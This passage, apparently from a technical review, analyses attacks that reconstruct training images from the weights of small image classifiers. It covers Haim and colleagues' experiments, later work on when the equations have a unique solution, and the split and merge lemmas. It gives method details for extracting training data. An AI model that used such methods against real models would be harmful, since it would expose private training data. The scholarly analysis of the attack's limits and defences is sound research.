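Haim and colleagues first tested the attack under very favourable conditions. They placed 20 points on a circle, with alternating labels of +1 and −1, and trained a three-layer network with 1,000 neurons per layer to classify them. They then scattered 100 random candidates over the plane, 50 with each label, and minimized the loss without any prior. The search recovered all 20 points, up to some noise.

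Many of the 100 candidates ended up somewhere else. To remove them, Haim and colleagues discarded every candidate with a multiplier below 5, because an input with a very small multiplier hardly affects the weights and so could be anything. They then deleted near-duplicates, defined as points within 0.03 of another point. An attacker could take both steps without the training set, but would have to choose the two cut-offs.

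This result is weak evidence about reconstructing images, because the problem in the plane is far more constrained. A network of this size has about a million weights, each giving one equation, while 100 candidates in the plane have 300 unknowns. That is more than 3,000 equations per unknown, compared with 1.3 in the CIFAR-10 search. The alternating labels probably help too, since every point lies between two points of the other class and so is likely to be on or near the margin.

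### Five hundred images

For the main experiments, Haim and colleagues trained one classifier to separate vehicles from animals in CIFAR-10 and another to separate odd from even digits in MNIST, a collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. Each training set had 500 images, half from each class. Both classifiers had the d-1000-1000-1 architecture, with biases only in the first layer. The starting weights had their usual sizes except in the first layer, where the standard deviation was $10^{-4}$, about 250 times smaller than usual for CIFAR-10 inputs.

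After a million training steps, each using all 500 images, both classifiers got every training label right. They also correctly classified 88.0% of new MNIST images and 77.6% of new CIFAR-10 images, so what they learned generalized beyond the training images.

Haim and colleagues then ran the attack 100 times on each classifier, with 100,000 steps per run. For each run they drew four settings at random: the learning rate, the size of the initial noise, $\alpha$ and $\lambda_{\min}$. One run took about half an hour on a single graphics processor, so attacking one classifier took about 50 hours. The 100 runs produced 100,000 candidates, or 200 for every training image.

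The paper shows the 45 best reconstructions from each classifier next to the training images they match. Haim and colleagues describe the reconstructions as very similar to the originals, but a bit noisy. They give no count of successful reconstructions beyond "dozens of samples".

In *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction*, Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues (2023) trained a two-class network of the same design on 500 CIFAR-10 images and counted good reconstructions of 40 of them, or 8%. They called a reconstruction good if its SSIM with the training image was above 0.4, a threshold they chose by eye. Almost all pairs above it looked alike, but so did some pairs below it. If the 2022 classifier behaved similarly, the 45 images shown are nearly all the attack recovered from it.

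Haim and colleagues wrote in their 2022 paper that the attack can reconstruct "a significant fraction of the training data", and later researchers often repeat this as "a large fraction". 8% of 500 photographs is hardly a large fraction, but the description fits the smaller training sets better. For a classifier trained on 50 CIFAR-10 images, Haim and colleagues show 24 reconstructions, nearly half of the training set.

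### Which images came back

According to the theory, the attack should recover only training examples on the margin, because the others have a multiplier of zero. Haim and colleagues tested this by finding the best reconstruction of each training image and plotting its SSIM against the network's output for that image. The good reconstructions, with an SSIM above 0.4, were of images on the margin.

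This is probably the best evidence in the paper that the attack works for the reason the theory gives. A search that only picked up the general look of a class would be more likely to match images far from the margin, which the network classifies most confidently. But not every image on the margin can be recovered. When Buzaglo and colleagues attacked a much wider network trained on 5,000 images, most of the images were on or close to the margin, but only a few dozen were reconstructed with an SSIM above 0.4.

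Recovery also became harder as the training set grew from 50 images to 100, 500 and 1,000 with the same architecture. This agrees with the number of equations per unknown in the search, which falls from 13 at 50 images to 0.7 at 1,000. Buzaglo and colleagues varied the network's width from 5 to 1,000 neurons per layer. With 10 training images, they recovered the whole training set from classifiers with more than 10 neurons per layer. With 500 images, they recovered no more than 8% from any network. At a width of 1,000, the equations outnumber the unknowns in the true training set by 2.7 to 1, so a surplus of equations evidently doesn't ensure that the search succeeds.

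### Runs outside the theorem

Haim and colleagues also attacked networks that break the premises of the theorem or depart from their main training setup.

| Change from the main setup | Training images | Final training loss | Test accuracy | Result of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 CIFAR-10 | $4.0 \times 10^{-6}$ | 78% | Dozens of images |
| Biases in all hidden layers | 500 CIFAR-10 | $4.3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 77% | Some high-quality images |
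| Gradients from batches of 50 | 500 CIFAR-10 | $4.0 \times 10^{-6}$ | 77% | Images on the margin |
| 10,000 steps | 500 CIFAR-10 | 0.0039 | 77% | Quality very similar to the main run |
| 10,000 steps | 500 MNIST | 0.014 | 87% | A large portion, in high quality |
| Usual starting weights | 10 CIFAR-10 | $8.3 \times 10^{-7}$ | 71% | Lower quality |
| Usual starting weights | 50 CIFAR-10 | $1.5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 74% | Lower quality |

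(The main text gives all training losses as below $10^{-6}$. The appendix, where these figures come from, lists somewhat higher values for most of the networks, but the difference is too small to matter for the theorem's premises.)

The attack worked on two networks that the theorem does not cover. One had biases in all its hidden layers, so it was not homogeneous. The other was an MNIST network that still misclassified some training images when its training stopped after 10,000 steps. An attacker can therefore succeed without all of the theorem's premises, which are sufficient conditions for the equations to hold in the limit.

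The size of the starting weights mattered much more. With the usual starting weights, Haim and colleagues report only "a strong signal" that some reconstructions correlate with training images, and they tested at most 50 images. Buzaglo and colleagues, several of whom worked on both papers, later wrote that such models did not yield reconstructed samples. Haim and colleagues conjecture that small starting weights bring the network close to a KKT point sooner, which other researchers had proved for certain linear models. The one-neuron example behaved the same way. This seriously restricts an attacker, because developers have no particular reason to shrink the first layer's starting weights by a factor of 250.

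The evidence on training time is less consistent. Haim and colleagues say in the main text that longer training improves the reconstructions. In the appendix, however, they find that quality is very similar after 10,000 steps and after a million, and suggest that the network may already be close enough to a KKT point at 10,000. They give no counts for these runs, so the size of any improvement is unclear.

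The 2022 attack did not work on convolutional networks, a common design for images in which each neuron takes input from a small patch, even though the theorem covers them. The equations hold in the limit for these networks too, so either training had not come close enough to the limit or the search could not solve the equations. Buzaglo and colleagues did recover images from convolutional networks after changing the training.

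### Two simpler attacks

An elaborate search is worthwhile only if simpler methods do worse. Haim and colleagues tried two on the same classifiers.

The first, model inversion, found 7 of the 20 points on the circle, the ones that lay at a peak or trough of the network's output. It generated 40,000 images for each image classifier, from many starting points and settings, but most were similar blurry composites.

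The second method was to look at the weights directly. Each neuron in the first layer has one input weight per pixel value, so its weights can be displayed as an image. The weights of at most 3 or 4 of the 1,000 neurons resembled training images, including an aeroplane in the CIFAR-10 network and the digits 5 and 8 in the MNIST network.

Stationarity explains why so few first-layer neurons look like training images. At a KKT point, each neuron's input weights are a weighted sum of training images, in these deeper networks as in two-layer ones. A neuron therefore looks like a single image only if that image dominates its sum. The attack can do better because it uses all 1,000 sums together, along with the equations for the deeper layers.

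### Scoring against the training set

All the image results depend on a matching procedure that uses the true training images. Haim and colleagues first stretch each candidate to fill the normal range of pixel values. For each training image, they compute its correlation with every candidate from all 100 runs and average the candidates whose correlation is at least 0.9 times the highest. They then compute the SSIM between this average and the training image, and sort the pairs from best to worst.

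Picking the best matches from 100,000 candidates can't by itself explain the clear reconstructions. Among 100,000 images of independent random pixels, the one most similar to a given CIFAR-10 photograph would have a correlation with it of only about 0.08. Averaging the images that match almost equally well might raise this to 0.15, which is still far too low for anyone to recognise the photograph.

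The calculation is less reassuring for blurry reconstructions near the threshold, because smooth images resemble one another far more than noise does. Haim and colleagues do not report the natural control, which would be to run the same matching against photographs from outside the training set and count how many score above 0.4. Their procedure also lets one candidate count as the reconstruction of several similar training images. Habani and colleagues use a stricter rule that pairs each candidate with at most one. In their experiments with 500 training images and no image prior, reconstructions from networks trained by gradient descent showed only coarse structure. Their attack differs in other ways too, so the matching rule alone may not explain the weaker result.

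After 100 runs, an outside attacker would have 100,000 images, many of them noise, and no training set to help identify the 40 or so that are genuine. Looking for realistic images would help, but realism can mislead. In *Training Data Reconstruction*, Runkel, Gandikota and colleagues (2024) examined Buzaglo and colleagues' published version of the attack. They showed five realistic-looking reconstructions, four of which ranked among the ten closest to actual training images. The fifth ranked 51st, and a viewer could single it out only by comparing it with the training set.

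Runkel and colleagues also started the search from CIFAR-10 photographs that the network had not been trained on, instead of from noise. Most of the candidates ended up close to their starting photographs, and the search recovered only one training image. A real attacker would be unlikely to start this way, but the experiment shows that the search can end at a natural photograph unrelated to the training set.

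The attacker's other disadvantages are smaller. The attacker has to tune the scale of the initial noise, but can try many scales, as Haim and colleagues did. With an untuned scale, Runkel and colleagues obtained at most three images that resembled natural ones, all very noisy. The attacker can probably also get the average training image, which Haim and colleagues subtracted before training, because a deployed classifier has to subtract it from new inputs. The filter that Haim and colleagues used on the circle, which discards candidates with small multipliers, needs no training data, although they did not test it on images. Later researchers proposed other ways to pick out good candidates.

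The experiments show that an ordinary gradient search can rebuild recognisable copies of some training images from the weights of these small classifiers in a couple of days. They did not test whether an outsider could tell which of the resulting images were genuine.

### What Haim and colleagues could not explain

Haim and colleagues were not sure why the reconstructions are noisy. The search may be too hard to finish, or the network may not have come close enough to a KKT point. A better search algorithm would help with the first problem, but even a perfect search would return slightly wrong images if the second is the cause.

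Haim et al. also ask whether only examples on the margin can be recovered. The stationarity condition can't be used to recover the others in the limit, but training always stops before the limit, and a different method might use information that this attack ignores.

The largest open question is still why the search finds actual training photographs. Refael and colleagues have since proved that without a prior the equations have infinitely many solutions, some of them arbitrarily far from the training data, so the equations alone do not explain the successes.

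## Whether the equations have only one solution

Having more equations than unknowns doesn't guarantee a single solution, because the form of the gradient in a ReLU network makes many of the equations repeat one another.

### Examples that switch on the same neurons

For each neuron $j$ that an input $x$ switches on, the gradient of a two-layer network has three parts:

$$\frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial w_j} = v_j\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial b_j} = v_j, \qquad \frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial v_j} = w_j \cdot x + b_j$$

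For a neuron that is off, all three are zero. The list of which neurons are on is the input's activation pattern. As long as the pattern stays the same, the whole gradient has the form $Ax + c$, where the matrix $A$ and the vector $c$ depend only on the weights and the pattern. Several examples with the same pattern therefore contribute

$$\sum_i \lambda_i y_i\,(A x_i + c) = A \sum_i \lambda_i y_i\, x_i + c \sum_i \lambda_i y_i$$

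to the stationarity condition. Any other group of examples with this pattern and the same two sums would contribute exactly as much.

Suppose two CIFAR-10 images of animals are on the margin and switch on the same neurons in a two-layer network with 1,000 neurons. The network has 3,074,000 weights, which give about 500 equations for each of the 6,146 unknowns in the two images and their multipliers. But these equations depend on the pair only through 3,073 numbers, so infinitely many other pairs satisfy them too.

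The outlook is better if every example on the margin has its own pattern. Suppose an attacker somehow knew the patterns. Dividing each neuron's equations by its output weight gives

$$\frac{w_j}{v_j} = \sum_{i\,:\,j \text{ on}} \lambda_i y_i\, x_i, \qquad \frac{b_j}{v_j} = \sum_{i\,:\,j \text{ on}} \lambda_i y_i,$$

which is a linear system in the products $\lambda_i x_i$ and the multipliers. (The equations for the output weights add nothing, because they reduce to $v_j^2 = \lVert w_j \rVert^2 + b_j^2$.) Take three neurons and two examples, one of which switches on neurons 1 and 2 and the other neurons 2 and 3. Neuron 1 then gives the first example by division, just as in the one-neuron network, and neuron 3 gives the second. If both examples switch on all three neurons, every neuron gives the same sum and the attacker can't separate them. In general the system has one solution when the patterns,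 written as lists of zeros and ones, are linearly independent.

A real attacker knows neither the patterns nor how many examples share each one. Habani and colleagues study uniqueness locally, asking whether the equations could still hold to first order after a tiny change to the true examples and multipliers. They prove that such a change can be ruled out only if there are enough equations. For gradient descent, they conjecture but do not prove that having enough equations is also sufficient. For Adam, they prove under a further condition that there are too few equations to rule it out.

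### Merging and splitting

Refael and colleagues turned this property of the gradient into two ways of making new solutions from old ones. Their merge lemma concerns two examples with the same label, the same pattern and positive multipliers. A single point can replace both:

$$x' = \frac{\lambda_1 x_1 + \lambda_2 x_2}{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2}, \qquad \lambda' = \lambda_1 + \lambda_2$$

For example, the inputs $(1, 0)$ with multiplier 1 and $(0, 1)$ with multiplier 3 merge into $(0.25, 0.75)$ with multiplier 4. The weighted sum of the inputs is $1 \cdot (1,0) + 3 \cdot (0,1) = (1, 3)$ before the merge and $4 \cdot (0.25, 0.75) = (1, 3)$ after it, and the multipliers total 4 in both cases. If the label is +1, the inputs therefore contribute the same amounts before and after the merge to a neuron that has output weight 0.5 and is on for these inputs, namely $(0.5, 1.5)$ to its input weights and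 2 to its bias.

The split lemma goes the other way. It replaces an example $x$ by two points on opposite sides of it, along any direction $\nu$:

$$x + t_1 \nu \ \text{ with multiplier } \ \frac{t_2}{t_1 + t_2}\lambda, \qquad x - t_2 \nu \ \text{ with multiplier } \ \frac{t_1}{t_1 + t_2}\lambda$$

The point that moves further gets the smaller multiplier, so their weighted average stays at $x$. Both points must have the same activation pattern and predicted class as $x$.

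Splitting $(0.25, 0.75)$ along $(1, -1)$ with $t_1 = 0.75$ and $t_2 = 0.25$ recovers the original pair. The same distances along $(1, 1)$ give $(1, 1.5)$ with multiplier 1 and $(0, 0.5)$ with multiplier 3, whose weighted sum is again $(1, 3)$. If all these points have the same pattern, an attacker who uses only the stationarity condition can't tell whether the training set contained the first pair, the second pair, or only $(0.25, 0.75)$. Both lemmas also hold for deeper ReLU networks, where the gradient still has the form $Ax + c$ while the pattern in every layer stays fixed.

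Knowing the margin would usually rule out splitting a point, but not merging two points that lie on the margin. Within one activation pattern, the network's output is also linear in $x$, up to a constant, so merging two points on the margin gives another point on the margin. Splitting usually raises the output at one new point and lowers it at the other, so one of them falls short of the margin. Refael and colleagues state in their proof that the new points satisfy primal feasibility. This is generally false, but their lemma doesn't depend on it, because they call any set of inputs a KKT set if it satisfies stationarity with non-negative multipliers. They use this definition because the attack of Haim and colleagues uses no other conditions.

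If the number of training examples is unknown, an attacker who enforced all four KKT conditions would still face many solutions. When inputs have $d \ge 2$ numbers, there are at least $d - 1$ independent directions in which the output doesn't change. A small enough split of a point into two along any of these directions keeps both points on the margin and switches no neuron, unless a neuron was exactly at its threshold.

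### Solutions far from the training data

Small splits would hardly protect anyone, because a slightly altered photograph is still recognisable. The fourth theorem of Refael and colleagues shows that the new points can lie arbitrarily far away. It assumes:

- a two-layer ReLU network that has reached an exact KKT point
- examples on the margin that do not span the input space, so that some direction $\nu$ is at right angles to all of them

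Suppose a unit vector $\nu$ is orthogonal to every example on the margin. By stationarity, each neuron's input weights $w_j$ are a weighted sum of these examples, so $w_j \cdot \nu = 0$ for every neuron. Adding any multiple of $\nu$ to an input therefore leaves every neuron and the output unchanged. This means we can split any margin example $x_l$ into $x_l + t\nu$ and $x_l - t\nu$ for any $t > 0$, and both new points are also on the margin. The squared distance from either new point to any original margin example $x_i$ is $\lVert x_l - x_i \rVert^2 + t^2$, so each new point is at least $t$ away from all of them.

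The condition on the data is easy to meet. Any 500 CIFAR-10 images span at most 500 of the 3,072 dimensions, which leaves at least 2,572 independent directions to move in. The theorem is stated for two-layer networks, but its main step also works for the deeper networks that Haim and colleagues attacked, because those networks' first-layer weights are also sums of training images. If such a network reached an exact KKT point, its equations would have solutions at any distance from the training set.

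Distant solutions can exist even when the training examples span the input space. In the two-neuron case of bad training above, the examples $(1, \tfrac14)$ and $(-1, \tfrac14)$ span the plane, but the only working neuron's weight vector points straight up. Moving the examples sideways doesn't change that neuron's input, so $(s, \tfrac14)$ and $(-s, \tfrac14)$ satisfy all four KKT conditions for every $s$, with the same multipliers.

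The 20 points on a circle, which Haim and colleagues recovered without a prior, also span the plane, so the fourth theorem doesn't apply to them. The thresholds of that network's neurons probably cut the plane into many small pieces with different patterns. Splitting a point within one of these pieces produces points close to the original, which may be why the search came so close to the true points.

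### Nearly flat data and unfinished training

Real data often come close to lying in a lower-dimensional space without lying in it exactly. The fifth theorem of Refael and colleagues covers two-layer networks at an exact KKT point when some direction $\nu$ of length 1 is nearly at right angles to the data, meaning that $|\nu \cdot x_i| \le \gamma$ for every $i$. Stationarity then gives $|w_j \cdot \nu| \le \gamma\,|v_j| \sum_i \lambda_i$, so moving along $\nu$ changes each neuron's input only slowly. An example $x$ can be split at any distances up to

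$$\min_j \frac{|w_j \cdot x + b_j|}{\gamma\, |v_j| \sum_i \lambda_i}$$

before any neuron switches. (The printed theorem omits $|v_j|$, which their eighth theorem includes, and it bounds $\nu \cdot x_i$ only from above, although the proof needs a bound on its size.)

Suppose the multipliers add up to 2 and the smallest ratio of $|w_j \cdot x + b_j|$ to $|v_j|$ is 0.5. Then the split can be 2.5 in each direction if the data have $\gamma = 0.1$, and 25 if they have $\gamma = 0.01$. To find a suitable direction, Refael and colleagues use the singular value decomposition, which gives how far the data extend along each of $d$ perpendicular directions. If $\nu$ is the direction along which they extend least, $\gamma$ is at most the smallest singular value.

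This guarantee can be weak for wide networks, because the bound depends only on the neuron closest to its threshold. Among 1,000 neurons, at least one is likely to be very close for any given image. The theorem also doesn't ensure that the new points stay on the margin.

The eighth theorem allows for training that stops early. If the true examples satisfy stationarity only up to an error of $\varepsilon$, the permitted distance becomes

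$$\min_j \frac{|w_j \cdot x + b_j|}{\varepsilon + \gamma\, |v_j| \sum_i \lambda_i},$$

and the new set satisfies stationarity with exactly the same error. The new points must again have the same predicted class as $x$. When the data are perfectly flat ($\gamma = 0$) and the nearest neuron's input is 0.5, an error of 0.12 allows a split of about 4, while an error of 0.001 allows 500.

An attacker might also have an upper bound on $\delta$, which limits how much an example off the margin may contribute. According to the ninth theorem, splitting $x_l$ raises $\delta$ by at most

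$$\Delta\delta = \lambda_l\,(t_1 + t_2) \sum_{j \text{ on}} |v_j| \Big( \varepsilon + \gamma\, |v_j| \sum_i \lambda_i \Big),$$

provided that this is smaller than the margin. For perfectly flat data and a fixed split, the increase shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$, so the attacker's bound rules out less and less as training goes on. The proof has a gap, however. An approximate KKT point requires every output to reach the margin, and the argument shows only that the new points keep the correct sign. An attacker who knew the margin exactly might notice a point that falls short.

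Refael and colleagues conclude that networks trained for longer are less susceptible to the attack. This conclusion goes further than the theorems, which bound how far away other solutions can lie but do not predict which one a search will find. Longer training also makes the true images fit the equations better, as it did in the one-neuron network.

The networks of Haim and colleagues are a good test of the argument. Gradient descent changes a first-layer neuron's input weights only by adding multiples of training images, so the part of $w_j$ at right angles to all the images never changes. Their starting weights were small, about $10^{-4}$, so moving a candidate by 50 along $\nu$ would change a typical neuron's input by about 0.005, compared with about 1.3 for starting weights of the usual size. The small starting weights made distant solutions much easier to construct, yet they also improved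 the attack. Whether distant solutions exist is evidently a poor predictor of whether a particular search succeeds.

### Undoing a split

The alternatives in all of these theorems come in pairs of points with the same label and pattern. An attacker can compute the pattern of every candidate and merge those whose patterns match. Merging $x + t_1\nu$ with $x - t_2\nu$ recovers $x$ and its original multiplier, however far apart the two points are.

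So if no two training examples on the margin share both a label and a pattern, merging undoes every split, including the very distant ones, and the attacker can do it without knowing what the images look like. Refael and colleagues describe reconstruction without prior knowledge as "fundamentally unreliable". Their theorems support this for an attacker who uses the search's output unchanged, but they don't rule out reliable reconstruction by an attacker who merges.

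If two training images share a pattern, merging returns their average. Two photographs rarely share a pattern across 1,000 unrelated neurons, but this becomes much more likely if training has made many neurons point in similar directions. Merging can also fail to rejoin the two halves of a split, because a real search returns only approximate solutions, in which the halves may differ on a few neurons close to their thresholds.

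The theorems do not rule out solutions to the equations with entirely different patterns, which could not be merged back into the training set. Nobody has shown that typical ReLU networks lack such solutions.

### Activations for which the solution is unique

The merge and split lemmas depend on the gradient being linear in the input, up to a constant, within each pattern. Shen and colleagues studied networks without this property, in which each neuron raises its input to a power $s$:

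$$\Phi(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} v_j\,(w_j \cdot x)^s$$

The power 1 gives the network without ReLUs whose equations depend only on $\sum_i \lambda_i y_i x_i$. With squares, the equations become

$$w_j = 2 v_j M w_j, \qquad v_j = w_j \cdot M w_j, \qquad M = \sum_i \lambda_i y_i\, x_i x_i^\top,$$

so the examples appear only through the $d \times d$ matrix $M$, their weighted second moments. This is still far too little. The examples $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, both with label +1 and multiplier 1, give the identity matrix, but so do $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(-0.8, 0.6)$, or any other rotation of the pair.

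Cubes and higher powers distinguish such pairs. They also rule out splitting one input into two. For example, replacing an input of 1 with 1.1 and 0.9, each with half the multiplier, leaves the average at 1 but raises the average of the cubes to 1.03.

The proof has two steps. For $s \ge 3$, stationarity for the input weights is

$$w_j = s\, v_j\, f(w_j), \qquad f(w) = \sum_i \lambda_i y_i\, (w \cdot x_i)^{s-1}\, x_i.$$

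The attacker doesn't know the function $f$, but each neuron gives its value at one point, since $f(w_j) = w_j / (s v_j)$. Each coordinate of $f$ is a polynomial whose terms all have degree $s - 1$. With $d = 2$ and $s = 3$, for instance, the terms are $w_1^2$, $w_1 w_2$ and $w_2^2$. Enough values at sufficiently different points determine all the coefficients, just as three points determine a parabola. The exact requirement is the rank condition

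$$\operatorname{rank}(K) = N = \binom{d + s - 2}{s - 1}, \qquad K_{pq} = (w_p \cdot w_q)^{s-1},$$

where $N$ is the number of possible terms and $K$ has one row and one column per neuron. Once $f$ is known, so is the tensor $T = \sum_i \lambda_i y_i\, x_i^{\otimes s}$, an array which for $s = 3$ holds the weighted sum of all products of three coordinates of the same example.

The second step takes the tensor apart. It assumes that the examples on the margin are linearly independent and have length 1. The attacker picks two random vectors $u$ and $u'$ and computes from $T$ the matrices

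$$M(u) = \sum_i \lambda_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot u)^{s-2}\, x_i x_i^\top$$

and $M(u')$. Both are built from the same examples but weight them differently, and the eigenvectors of $M(u')\,M(u)^{-1}$ are the examples themselves. Take $s = 3$ and the examples $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, with multiplier 1 and label +1. For $u = (1, 0)$ and $u' = (1, 1)$, the product is

$$M(u')\,M(u)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 7/3 \end{pmatrix},$$

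and its eigenvectors point along $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$.

This proves identifiability, with small exceptions. The weights don't determine the sign of each example, because in a cubic network $-x$ with label −1 satisfies the same conditions as $x$ with label +1. The paper's formula for the multipliers is correct only when the examples are orthogonal, but solving linear equations gives the multipliers once the examples are known. The assumption that every example has length 1 supplies information that the weights lack, since without it a longer input with a smaller multiplier would fit equally well.

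### The width that the proof requires

The matrix $K$ can't have rank $N$ unless the network has at least $N$ neurons. That number grows very quickly with the size of the input:

| Input | $d$ | Neurons needed for cubes | Neurons needed for fourth powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three numbers | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| MNIST image | 784 | 307,720 | 80,622,640 |
| CIFAR-10 image | 3,072 | 4,720,128 | 4,836,557,824 |

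Shen and colleagues describe the networks they cover as "moderately wide". That description fits the first row, but a cubic network for CIFAR-10 would need about 14.5 billion weights, over 3,500 times as many as the main network of Haim and colleagues.

Width alone isn't enough either, because the rank condition also depends on where the neurons point after training. Suppose the training set is three examples at right angles to one another, all with label +1. Six neurons can meet the condition for cubes if one points at each example and one at the sum of each pair. If training instead points each neuron at one of the three examples, the rank stays at 3 however many neurons there are, though an attacker could then read the examples off the weights. The theorem assumes the rank condition, and Shen and colleagues do not show that training leads to networks that satisfy it.

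The condition also severely restricts the data. If the examples on the margin didn't span the input space, all the neurons' input weights, which are sums of those examples, would lie in a smaller space and the rank would fall below $N$. The examples must therefore span all $d$ dimensions, and since they must also be linearly independent, there must be exactly $d$ of them. For CIFAR-10, $d$ is 3,072, so the experiments' training sets of 500 images are too small. They instead meet the condition in the fourth theorem of Refael and colleagues, that the data do not span the input space.

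The result also doesn't extend to ReLU networks. For a ReLU neuron without a bias, the function corresponding to $f$ is the sum of $\lambda_i y_i x_i$ over the examples that activate the neuron. This sum jumps whenever an example crosses the neuron's threshold, so it isn't a polynomial and no fixed number of values determines it everywhere. Shen and colleagues say their theorem offers "a principled explanation for the empirical success" of earlier attacks. It's hard to see how, since those attacks were on ReLU networks, for which the split lemma explicitly gives further solutions.

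The theorem also assumes an exact KKT point. Shen and colleagues leave approximate reconstruction to future work and conjecture that some examples can be approximately recovered even from networks too narrow to satisfy the rank condition.

### Splitting candidates to improve the search

Shen and colleagues also use splitting to help the attacker. Gradient descent on the candidates often stalls where the loss is nearly flat, and replacing one candidate by two can open up a way down. Their algorithm alternates between two phases:

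1. Run ordinary gradient descent on the candidates and multipliers until progress slows.
2. For each candidate, compute a splitting matrix, which measures how the loss would change if the candidate were divided in two. If its lowest eigenvalue is sufficiently negative, replace the candidate by two copies moved slightly apart along the corresponding eigenvector, each with half the multiplier.

The splitting matrix is

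$$S(x_i) = -2\lambda_i \sum_p r_p\, \nabla_x^2\, g_p(x_i),$$

where $r_p$ is the amount by which the candidates' sum misses weight $p$, and $g_p(x_i)$ is candidate $i$'s label times the derivative of the network's output with respect to that weight. A split of size $\eta$ changes the loss by about $\tfrac12 \eta^2$ times the lowest eigenvalue.

With an exact ReLU, each $g_p$ is a linear function plus a constant within a pattern, so its second derivatives are zero, which makes $S$ zero. A split then leaves the loss unchanged, as in the lemma of Refael and colleagues. The experiments used ReLU networks, so the curvature that guides the splits presumably comes from the smoothed ReLU derivative that Haim and colleagues introduced.

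Splitting adds little computing time. Shen and colleagues checked for splits every 20,000 to 40,000 steps, which took about two minutes for 1,000 candidates, while a full run took about half an hour. Splitting also helps an attacker who starts with too few candidates. In tests with fewer candidates than training images, the ordinary search stalled, while the version with splitting kept improving.

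The main test used classifiers trained on 100 images and an attack that also requires the network's starting weights. Shen and colleagues picked 25 training images each from CIFAR-10 and MNIST whose reconstructions passed a quality threshold either with or without splitting. Splitting improved 21 of the 25 reconstructions in each data set. The selection favours splitting somewhat, because an image could qualify even if only its reconstruction with splitting passed the threshold. Across the whole CIFAR-10 training set, most of the gains were in images that the attack already reconstructed fairly well, and poor reconstructions changed little.

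The gains were less impressive for Haim and colleagues' attack, which uses only the final weights. On 500 MNIST images, most reconstructions improved or stayed about the same, and the improvements were mainly cleaner backgrounds and sharper digits. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, many scores rose, but a single run still gave only a few reasonable reconstructions. Splitting seems to help when an attack already works, but there is little evidence that it can make a failing attack succeed.

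### A unique solution may still be hard to find

Even if the equations have only one solution, an attacker needs a procedure that finds it in reasonable time. The uniqueness proof for cubic networks gives a procedure, but at the size of CIFAR-10 the matrix $K$ would have at least 22 trillion entries. Shen and colleagues did not use this procedure in their experiments.

They prove that the splitting algorithm converges if the loss has bounded second and third derivatives, reaching a point where the loss has almost no slope and doesn't curve sharply downwards in any direction. Such a point can be a local minimum with a loss well above zero, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the algorithm finds the training set, even when the equations have only one solution.

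When the attacker has better information, a proof can show both that the solution is unique and how to find it. *Reconstructing Training Data from Model Gradient, Provably* (Wang, Lee and Lei, 2023) shows that a single gradient, taken at randomly chosen weights, identifies the training examples under mild assumptions, and it gives an efficient algorithm based on tensor decomposition. Random weights do not depend on the data, whereas training can leave many neurons pointing the same way. Iurada and colleagues also benefit from randomness, since the first layer of their model is random, and there having far more weights than $nd$ does provide enough information to identify the individual examples. However, their proof starts from the whole space spanned by the examples' features, and the trained weights of a two-class network are only one vector in that space.

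For ReLU networks, even a search that keeps lowering the loss can move away from the training set. Shen and colleagues ran the original attack on a classifier trained on 500 images. Without splitting, the loss fell steadily, but the reconstructions improved at first and then got worse. This could happen because the equations have other solutions, or because the network is not exactly at a KKT point, so the true images do not give the lowest possible loss. Either way, an attacker who watches only the loss would not know when to stop.

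## What the attacker's prior knowledge contributes

The equations alone can't explain why the 2022 search ended at real photographs, since they have infinitely many other solutions. Refael and colleagues attribute the result to the attacker's prior knowledge of roughly where the data lay, which let the search start there. They conclude that the equations alone need not reveal the training set, that longer training makes a network safer, and that developers can protect their data by shifting it by a secret amount before training.

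### Where outside knowledge enters

Haim and colleagues call only one part of their attack a prior, the penalty on pixel values outside the range from −1 to 1. This constraint is weak because moving a CIFAR-10 image a distance of 10 in a noise-like direction changes a typical pixel by only 0.18. The penalty keeps solutions from being arbitrarily far from the training images but still allows infinitely many, including some with enough noise to spoil a photograph.

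Habani and colleagues attacked the networks of Haim and colleagues with and without a penalty based on the known pixel range. On CIFAR-10, the 30 best reconstructions had an average SSIM of 0.234 with the penalty and 0.229 without it. On MNIST, the figures were 0.406 and 0.346. Networks trained with the Muon optimizer gave recognisable CIFAR-10 images even without a penalty, so reconstruction doesn't require knowing the pixel range.

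Choosing the number of candidates also draws on some prior knowledge, since an outsider wouldn't know the size of the training set. A large overestimate would probably work, as it did for the points on the circle. But extra candidates also allow wrong solutions. For example, 1,000 candidates are just enough to split each of 500 training images in two.

The last factor is the scale of the random noise from which the candidates start. Haim and colleagues drew the noise's standard deviation at random between $10^{-6}$ and 1 for each run. This scale does not appear in the loss, but it seems to matter more than the penalty does.

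### Why it helps to start small

Under the conditions of the fourth theorem of Refael and colleagues, each candidate has a part within the span of the margin examples and a part $r_i$ at right angles to it, to which no neuron responds. Only one term of the stationarity loss contains these parts:

$$\sum_j \Big\lVert \sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i\, a_{ij}\, r_i \Big\rVert^2$$

Here $a_{ij}$ measures how strongly the output for candidate $i$ responds to the input of neuron $j$. The term is quadratic in the $r_i$ and zero when they are all zero, so gradient descent with small steps never increases their combined length. The distant solutions in the theorem differ from the training set only in the $r_i$. A search without a penalty can therefore reach them only if it starts far away.

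Starting near zero thus acts as a prior, although it requires no knowledge of photographs. An attacker could also remove the $r_i$ by confining the candidates to the span of the first-layer weights, which is also the span of the margin examples if the neurons' activation patterns vary enough. Neither starting near zero nor confining the candidates rules out wrong solutions within the span. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* proposes an attack that exploits low-dimensional structure in the data.

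The argument may explain why Runkel and colleagues got poor results from Buzaglo and colleagues' version of the attack when they left the scale untuned and used noise with a standard deviation of 1. In CIFAR-10, this noise has a length of about 55. With 500 training images, the part of it at right angles to all of them would have a length of about 51. A typical photograph, after subtracting the average image, has a length of about 14. The search has to remove all the noise at right angles to the training images, but the loss penalizes only weighted sums of it across candidates, where noise from different candidates can cancel.

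### Points on a sphere

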